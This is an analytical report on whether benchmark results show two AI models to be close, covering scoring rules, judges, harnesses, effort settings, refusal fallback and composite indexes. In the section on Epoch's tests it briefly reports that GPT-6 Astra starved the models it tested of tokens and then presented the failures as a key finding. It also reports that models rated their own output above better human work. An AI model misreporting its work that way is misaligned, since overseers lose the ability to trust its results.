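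AA-Briefcase applies rubrics to longer projects. People with experience at companies such as Google and McKinsey built four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, with thousands of emails and chat messages that sometimes contradict each other. The model has to use this material to produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

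Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell further. A candidate could therefore look close to the reference model when the prompt contains all the information needed, but fall behind when that information is spread across several files.

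Benchmark designers also have to decide how to turn the checks into a score. When AA-Briefcase came out in June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual checks, but it passed every check on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

Suppose a task has 40 criteria, and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of meeting them all is

*p*^40

A model that meets 98% of criteria then passes 45% of tasks, and a model that meets 97% passes 30%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore widens a 1-point gap under partial credit to 15 points. Among weaker models, it hides gaps instead. Models that meet 80% and 60% of criteria are 20 points apart with partial credit, but both pass almost no tasks. A model's mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult tasks, so real pass rates are higher than this formula predicts.

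A threshold slightly below 100% is a compromise. If the models in the example can miss up to two of the 40 criteria (a 95% threshold), they pass 95% and 88% of tasks, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.

Which score is more useful depends on whether someone will fix the mistakes before the work is used. A lawyer who reads every draft anyway benefits from a model that gets 97% of each draft right. A company that sends out tax returns unread needs to know how many are completely correct. A claim that two models are close is more convincing if it holds under both scoring rules.

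### Head-to-head comparison and Elo ratings

For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis turns head-to-head judgments into Elo ratings by finding the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit the judge's choices. In February 2026 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the comparisons included no human work. The ratings therefore can't show whether any of the models is good enough to replace a professional. Two models could be hundreds of points apart even if a client would reject everything they produced. But the benchmark can still rank models that outperform professionals, as long as the judge can tell which work is better.

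A rating also depends on the other models in the test. Suppose a candidate and a reference model each win half of their direct comparisons, but the candidate beats a third model 80% of the time and the reference model beats it 65% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings put the candidate about 37 points ahead of the reference model, even though they are even head-to-head. Anyone judging how close two models are should look at their direct comparisons as well as their ratings.

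AA-Briefcase uses a rubric to grade correctness and has a judge compare models' work head to head, separately for quality of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis then merges the three results into one Elo rating. At launch, Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, but Opus 4.8 tied with it for the lead on presentation, so a comparison of presentation alone would have shown the two models as equal. Opus 5's later lead of 146 points over Fable 5 could come mostly from correctness or mostly from presentation, and the combined rating doesn't show which.

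The 91 tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they form only four clusters, one for each project.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid artificial tasks by testing models on the work its own staff do. Epoch AI first tried this in February 2026, when researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and moving a finished article onto two websites. The agents failed all three. After about forty comments from Ho, Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

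Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

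In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the standard that Epoch applies to its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%, and would have rejected or revised all of the work these scores describe.

The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

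Hong and colleagues removed one simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task keeps room for stronger models to score higher, but it also leaves out work that a buyer could already give Fable 5.1.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models and again graded their work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

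| Round | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | 0 points |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: about 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | 17 points |

The November gap is striking because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's index score as 174. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, while the two tied on Epoch's own work. Two models with similar index scores can therefore differ substantially in how much of an employer's work they get right.

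The scoring rule matters here too. Fable 5.2 failed about 18% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 35%, so an editor would have about half as much to correct in Fable 5.2's work. But if only finished tasks count, the models tie, because neither finished any. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". GPT-6.2 Astra's work did not match the standard at Epoch, though it may do so at other employers.

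The main weakness of these tests is that they have few tasks. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference is 20 / √11, or about 6 points. With so few tasks, a 90% interval also extends 1.81 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645. A 17-point lead would have an interval from about 6 to 28 points, which would be good evidence of a real lead but would leave its size very uncertain. By the same calculation, the October tie is compatible with a true lead of up to 11 points for either model, so it did not show that the models were close.

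Comparing the two rounds adds another uncertainty, because any change in the tasks or grading would also change the averages. The table alone is not enough to conclude that OpenAI's model made no progress in a month.

Epoch is also a single employer, and a research institute with its own taste in charts and articles is not typical of companies that buy AI models. A law firm could find a much smaller gap, or one in the other direction. For example, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's 206-task benchmark. Epoch's method is probably more useful than its numbers. Its staff know what good work looks like in their own field, and another employer could run a similar test on a dozen of its own jobs.

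### Differences between professions

"Knowledge work" covers jobs with little in common, so a combined score such as the one for APEX-Agents can hide large differences between professions.

The data company Surge AI runs separate tests for several fields. Its tax test has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, including individual returns, partnerships and estates. The model has to go through the client's records and find problems that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it reaches 95% on the rubric. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* gives these results, in percent, for three Anthropic models:

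| Test | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10.8 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Finance | 40.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 |
| Work in a simulated start-up | 70.8 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 6.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 29.1 | 23.1 | 30.3 | 7.2 |
| Healthcare | 34.0 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 17.1 |

The three models score within 2 points of each other in tax but differ by up to 17 points in healthcare. Someone who tested only tax would miss a gap that matters to a hospital choosing among them.

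The tax result is also weak evidence that the models are close even in tax. Their scores match 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, which would be five attempts per task. The standard error of the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by the unpaired formula, is 2.7 points if all 250 attempts are independent and 6 points if a model always gets the same result on the same task. Even with the smaller standard error, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 6 points. All three models fail roughly nine attempts in ten, which leaves little room for a gap between their scores.

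Surge's results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 vary as well:

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 22.0% | 11.2% | Opus 5 by 10.8 points |
| Finance | 23.8% | 18.3% | Opus 5 by 5.5 points |
| Work in a simulated start-up | 68.7% | 70.3% | Fable 5 by 1.6 points |
| Everyday questions (Elo) | 1055 | 1099 | Fable 5 by 44 points |
| Writing (Elo) | 1047 | 1110 | Fable 5 by 63 points |

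Opus 5 passed almost twice as many healthcare tasks as Fable 5, but the professional writers who judged the writing test preferred Fable 5. On the standard Elo scale, a 63-point lead means an expected score of 59%. Fable 5's leads on the two Elo tests are probably real, because the 95% intervals for the two models' ratings do not overlap on either test.

Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 "comes close" therefore understates its performance in healthcare and finance and somewhat overstates it in writing. The Elo results also contrast with Opus 5's 114-point lead on GDPval-AA. The tasks differ, which may explain the contrast, but the judges differ too, because GDPval-AA uses a language model as the judge.

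Several of the companies behind these benchmarks have a commercial interest in the results. Surge, Mercor and Scale AI sell training data and expert labor to AI developers, so they benefit from tests that show how much models still have to learn. This interest is more likely to affect how hard the tasks are than which of two models wins. A developer that has bought similar practice tasks from the same company could have an advantage. OpenAI, which created GDPval, competes with the other developers whose models it tested.

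### How judges go wrong, and what helps

Even careful experts disagree about which of two reports is better, and their random errors shrink the measured gap, as scoring errors do in automatic tests. Suppose the candidate's work is truly better in 70% of comparisons, but a judge picks the worse piece 20% of the time. The candidate then wins

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

of comparisons, and its apparent lead falls from 147 Elo points to 85. Two such judges, working independently, would agree with each other 68% of the time, so a tester can use the agreement rate to estimate how much noise there is.

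Adding judges brings the 62% closer to 70%, whereas adding tasks only makes the 62% more precise. If three judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time, and the apparent lead rises to 114 points. Extra votes will not remove a bias that the judges share. The original Remote Labor Index study had three judges per project, and GDPval had at least two.

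Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety tried this for the Remote Labor Index with an agent that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client might. The testers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four older systems matched the human rate of about 3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

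| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people accepted 15 projects and the automated judge accepted 43, so people had rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted. The judge ranked all the models almost as people did (rank correlation 0.90), but it measured Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 as 0.9 points instead of 2.1. A judge that ranks models well can therefore still be too inaccurate to show that two of them are close.

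Attractive presentation can fool a judge. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a 3D model that was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety argues that automated judges miss such problems because they, like the models they grade, have trouble operating professional software.

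Scoring correctness and appearance separately helps, as AA-Briefcase's results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show, and so does giving human judges time to check the work. Doctors, lawyers and engineers check every citation and run every line of code in Surge's test of everyday questions. Brand and Burnham worry that too little is known about whether GDPval's judges thought like paying customers or reacted to superficial qualities. The Remote Labor Index at least tells its judges to judge as a reasonable client would.

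Models can also be biased toward their own work. In Epoch's November test, they rated their own output above better work by people. If a judge made by OpenAI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a similar bias could create a gap or hide one. The tester can guard against this by using a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. Artificial Analysis did so when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, if it was still using Gemini as the judge. The tester can also remove the models' names and show each pair twice in opposite orders, in case the judge favors whichever piece comes first.

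Even with these precautions, people still need to grade the work of the models in the claim. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge matched people's average acceptance rate for older models, but accepted more than twice as much of the newer models' work as people did. A developer who relies on an automated judge should have experts grade a sample of both the candidate's and the reference model's work, and check that the gap between the two models is about the same as the one the judge found.

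## How test setup, effort and refusals change the result

Testers can measure how much the test conditions matter by keeping the model the same and changing only the harness, the effort setting or the treatment of refusals. The score sometimes changes by more than the gap between two models that a developer calls close.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs in two harnesses:

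| Effort setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

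In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for long tasks. With these, Astra keeps its private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces the older parts.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings in the official harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The original settings discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again. They also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

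The two scores usually quoted for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With both at max effort, the gap is 36 points instead of 37, so nearly all of the difference comes from the harness. At low effort the gap is 80 points. Effort makes little difference in the Provider Adapter, where all the scores are too close to 100% to vary much. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so Astra's 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max may differ by chance.

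Max effort was also the cheapest setting in both harnesses. A model that understands a game probably needs fewer actions to finish it, which can save more than the extra reasoning costs.

The Standard score better shows how models from different developers compare when they all get the same minimal support. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets from Astra in OpenAI's own products. A comparison between two models should use the same kind of harness for both, but many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The technology site TNW also published this comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

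Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the Standard harness, 32 points below Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in a harness that let it search a log of the game and write its own programs. The two models therefore look far apart or level depending on the harness.

The second result is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Strands Agents used the 25 public games, which anyone can study while building a harness, and both models scored near 100%, too high to show a difference between them. A harness that works on familiar games may also fail on new ones. The Decoder reports that with a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. This is one reason ARC Prize kept the Standard harness, since it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who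 build harnesses.

### Harnesses for coding

Harness effects in coding are usually much smaller. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was best for every model.

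But there were exceptions, and one of them would change the answer to whether two models are close. These are the first-run results on about 445 easier tasks:

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 78.2% | 4.5 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 79.3% | 3.4 points |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 70.1% | 12.8 points |

The measured gap is within a 5-point margin in two of the harnesses and far outside it in the third, OpenCode. The likely cause of this difference is a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen's response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. The limit ended 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks. The number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

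Developers often build harnesses for their own models, which might give those models an advantage. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 private tasks and found no advantage on average. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one.

The average for Opus 4.8 combines opposite results. With Anthropic's harness, the model scored 9 points lower on tasks from real software projects and 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so another study needs to confirm it. If it holds up, a developer could make Opus 4.8 look closer to a rival by choosing the harness that suits the mix of tasks.

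Memory may explain why the harness mattered so much more on ARC-AGI-3. A coding model can usually reread the files it has changed, but Astra in the Standard harness could recover its earlier reasoning only from its notes. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large effect in coding too when memory was scarce. When the model had room for only 20,480 tokens, a harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

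The harness can affect cost more than score. In Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. A claim that one model costs half as much as another may therefore be true only in some harnesses.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even larger difference in tokens. One harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The difference in cost would probably be smaller, because much of the total is likely to be earlier text that the harness resends at every step, which developers charge less for.

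### Effort and cost

A score-against-cost curve plots a model's score at each effort setting against its average cost per task. The model whose curve reaches the highest score is better when money doesn't matter, but on a fixed budget the better model is the one that scores higher at that cost.

Comparing peak scores can rank the models differently from comparing scores at a fixed budget. Suppose the candidate scores 60% when it can spend $3 per task and 62% at $8, while the reference model scores 45% at $3 and 70% at $8. The reference model has the higher peak, but the candidate is 15 points ahead at $3. This can happen when the reference model is expensive per token and has to cut its reasoning short to stay within the budget.

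In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, Fable 5.1's highest Intelligence Index score is 53, compared with 51 for Opus 5. But Fable 5.1 costs $2.37 per task even at its lowest effort setting, while Opus 5 costs as little as $1.10. A buyer with a budget of $2 per task could use only Opus 5.

CursorBench, the coding test on which Anthropic placed Opus 5 "within 0.5%" of Fable 5, shows a similar trade-off. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32, so Anthropic apparently meant half a percentage point. Fable 5 ran at max effort, so to compare the models at equal cost, a tester would also need Fable 5's score at a setting that costs about $8 per task.

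A model from a cheaper range can cost more to use, as Opus 5.5 did compared with Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% on its index of professional tasks at $32.14 per test, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.8% at $28.71. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored higher than both and cost less, with 68.9% at $15.68.

Savings also vary by domain. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5 on coding at less than half the cost per task. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost 75% more. OpenAI had raised the price per token to 2.5 times Sol's. Astra used so many fewer tokens on coding that the higher price hardly mattered, but it used only about 10% fewer on the broader index.

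More effort doesn't always produce a better score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes two coding tests, FrontierBench and Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, on which Opus 5 did slightly worse at max effort than one level lower. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the FrontierCode benchmark, offered the explanation that Opus 5 tends to rewrite code it didn't need to touch at higher effort. FrontierCode counts such changes as errors. In one task, Opus 5 changed a single character at low effort, but at extra-high effort it also reworked 34 lines of surrounding code.

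This explanation may not account for both drops. FrontierBench checks whether the finished work passes its tests, so unnecessary changes should lower the score only if they break something. With 74 tasks, a slight drop could also be chance. Whatever the cause, a tester who runs every model at max effort may miss a model's best score. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5 in joint first place on its coding index based on its score at the extra-high setting.

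### When another model answers

When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the fallback model. Customers who use the API get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on, so a tester has to decide how to score the blocked tasks.

Let *q* be the share of tasks that go to the fallback model, *a* the success rate of Fable 5 on the tasks it handles itself, and *b* the success rate of the fallback model on the rest. The two scores are then:

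- With fallback: (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*
- With blocked tasks as failures: (1 − *q*)*a*

Vals AI published both kinds of score for several tests:

| Test | Model | With fallback | Blocked tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Vals Index | Opus 5 | 74.82% | 74.47% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
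| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus 5 | 84.64% | 81.27% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters blocked, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as wrong. The difference of 37.62 points is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so at least 38% of the questions went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all questions correctly itself, so at most 44% went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. The 93.18% is a joint score for two models, and the 55.56% mostly measures how often the filters blocked a question.

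The Vals Index hardly changed, because few successes on it depended on Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench and three academic tests, including GPQA, as the ones that fallback mainly affected. Vals AI's (2026) results for Opus 5 put it within half a point of Fable 5 on the index under both scoring rules. This is good evidence that the two models are close on average in this kind of work, but the index alone does not show what happens to a user with chemistry questions.

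On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 0.4 points when scored with fallback but trails it by 2.2 points when scored without. Vals AI also ran the models at different effort settings, with Opus 5 at high and Fable 5.1 at max. It used Opus 5 as one of Fable 5.1's fallback models, so Opus 5 may have produced some of the successes credited to Fable 5.1.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that another model helped with 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks. The percentages it gives correspond to 60 passes, 28 of them without help. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone, compared with a 16% success rate on the tasks where it had help. The 42% is not a fair estimate of its ability on the whole test, because the 67 tasks didn't trigger the filters and may have been easier.

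On longer tasks, two models can contribute to the same work. The biology software company LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had started the analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. If a fallback model finishes the task, the result depends on how well it continues what Fable 5.1 began. A tester may not notice the switch, because Claude Code records it in a separate log and not in the answer, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

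The fallback rate depends on the subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks on its Intelligence Index and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2% on the office work in GDPval-AA. Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of sessions are affected, but a session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable. The Decoder notes that fallback can also raise the cost, because customers still pay for the redirected requests.

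Sometimes a safety rule prevents a test. ARC Prize doesn't let developers keep any of its private test data, which conflicts with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. ARC Prize therefore declined to test Fable 5, so its private games can't be used to check whether Opus 5 is close to Fable 5.

### The product or the model underneath

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two leaderboards for its benchmark GDPx, partly because of refusals. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI research and development (which SemiAnalysis calls recursive self-improvement), hardware design, materials science, alignment and software engineering. SemiAnalysis chose fields in which it expects the best models to be worth their price, and 14 specialized companies helped write the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported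 in *GDPx* that the top score at the launch in early November was 12%, which leaves models plenty of room to improve. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero.

By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led the main leaderboard with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The standard error of that 2.9-point gap could be as large as 3.8 points by the unpaired formula, so the order could easily be due to chance.

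The second leaderboard leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes block a task, and gives partial credit in finance and law. Kan and colleagues argue that either leaderboard could be correct, and OpenAI leads both. But because the two leaderboards differ in two ways, a change in a model's rank between them doesn't show whether the filters or the partial credit caused it. At launch, the second leaderboard only dropped the three domains, which made it easier to interpret.

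The argument for testing the product as sold is that customers can't buy anything else. A biologist gains nothing from knowledge that the filters keep the model from using. At the launch of GDPx, Kan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, and cited this as an example of how much filters matter when choosing a model. The drawback is that a developer can change its filters at any time, which would make the score outdated even if the model stayed the same. A benchmark may also contain far more blocked topics than a particular customer's work does.

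Testing the underlying model avoids mistaking refusals for a lack of ability. If an expensive model lost points only for declining to answer, the result would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a cheaper model has caught up with it. Some approved customers also get a version with fewer filters, such as Mythos 5. But for everyone else, this test measures a model they can't use.

Anthropic claims that Opus 5 comes close to the "frontier intelligence" of Fable 5. Fable 5 is a product, but "frontier intelligence" sounds like a description of the underlying model. A tester can cover both meanings by reporting one gap for all tasks, with each product set up as a customer would use it, and another for only the tasks that both models finished without fallback. The second gap can't support a claim about biology if the filters removed most of the biology tasks.

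### What a comparison must report

At a minimum, a published comparison should include the following for each model:

- The exact model version and the date of the test.
- The harness, its version and how it handles long conversations. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular coding harnesses put out more than two releases a day.
- The effort setting, and whether customers can use it. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, using a setting that it doesn't sell.
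- The number of attempts per task, and whether the score is their average or counts any success. A model that solves 60% of tasks on one attempt would solve 84% within two if the attempts were independent.
- The tools, including internet access. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix in 71% of attempts.
- The budget in time, steps, tokens or money, and what happens when it runs out. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 attempts that hit the 20-minute limit had already produced a working patch.
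- The number of refusals and how the tester scored them. This should include refusals by the model itself as well as by its filters, since Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra but itself declines some tasks that the old filters blocked.
- The fallback rate in each domain as a share of tasks, the name of the fallback model, and the score with and without its help.

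## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

A thorough comparison of two models can find a dozen or more gaps, some favoring each model. A combined index turns a model's results into a single number, which is easier to put in a headline. Opus 5 scored one point above Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and two points below it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both results fit Anthropic's claim that the models are close. But an index, like a simple average, can hide large gaps in individual domains.

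### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average. Version 5.0, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
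| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. The 15% for AA-Omniscience is made up of 10% for the share of factual questions a model answers correctly and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

An average needs all the tests on one scale. Most of them already produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts with the formula

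(Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1500 becomes 50%, and a lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 percentage points on the test, or 0.75 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead of 2000, the same lead would count twice as much, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%.

A test with a small weight can also have a large effect if models differ widely on it. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. At a weight of 5%, that difference changes the gap between their index scores by about two points.

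Chance can also produce small gaps between index scores. If two models' results differ on one task in five on every test, with one attempt per task, the standard error of the gap between their index scores is about 1.4 points, even without counting AA-Briefcase. Nearly all of this error comes from the coding and science tests, which have only 40 to 132 tasks each but make up half of the index. Artificial Analysis makes three to five attempts at each of those tasks, which reduces the error somewhat. Opus 5's one-point lead over Fable 5 came from an older version of the index with different tests, but chance could easily produce a lead that small on this version.

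### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a candidate model and a reference model get these scores in the four categories:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Candidate model | 66 | 62 | 44 | 68 | 60 |
| Candidate's lead | +6 | −8 | −6 | +8 | 0 |

The models tie on the index, although the candidate is 8 points behind in coding and 6 points behind in science.

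Now suppose a software company gives coding a weight of 40% and the other categories 20% each. The gap in the index is the sum of the category gaps multiplied by their weights:

(0.2 × 6) + (0.4 × −8) + (0.2 × −6) + (0.2 × 8) = −1.6

The reference model now scores 62 and the candidate 60.4. If the company had given the 40% weight to general ability instead, the candidate would have led by 1.6 points. Both sets of weights are reasonable, since they suit different buyers. But even with the heavier weight on coding, an 8-point deficit in coding becomes a gap of only 1.6 points in the index, so the company would learn more from the coding scores themselves.

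Two models with the same index score can have different strengths. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 when Astra came out, but Astra hallucinated much less and scored 6 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. It scored about 80 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, and 2 to 3 points lower on tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents. A company that wanted reliable facts had a good reason to switch to Astra, while one that wanted office work done might have preferred the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

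Category scores make such differences visible. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language model designs shows each model's scores in the four categories next to its total score.

### The same two models on different versions

On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 66 and Astra at 61 on version 4.1.1 of its index. Later that month, it scored both models at 53 on version 4.3. It tested both at max effort each time, so the five-point gap disappeared because the index changed.

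The version history shows two updates in between. The weights for version 4.1.1 are the ones that Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced with version 4.1 in June:

| Test | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer support) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (2.1) | 10% (2.1) | 10% (4.0) |
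| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% |

Tests that were not in version 4.1.1 make up 40% of version 4.3, counting the new Terminal-Bench. Most of these tests were harder, which explains why both models' scores fell, Fable 5.1's by 13 points and Astra's by only 8.

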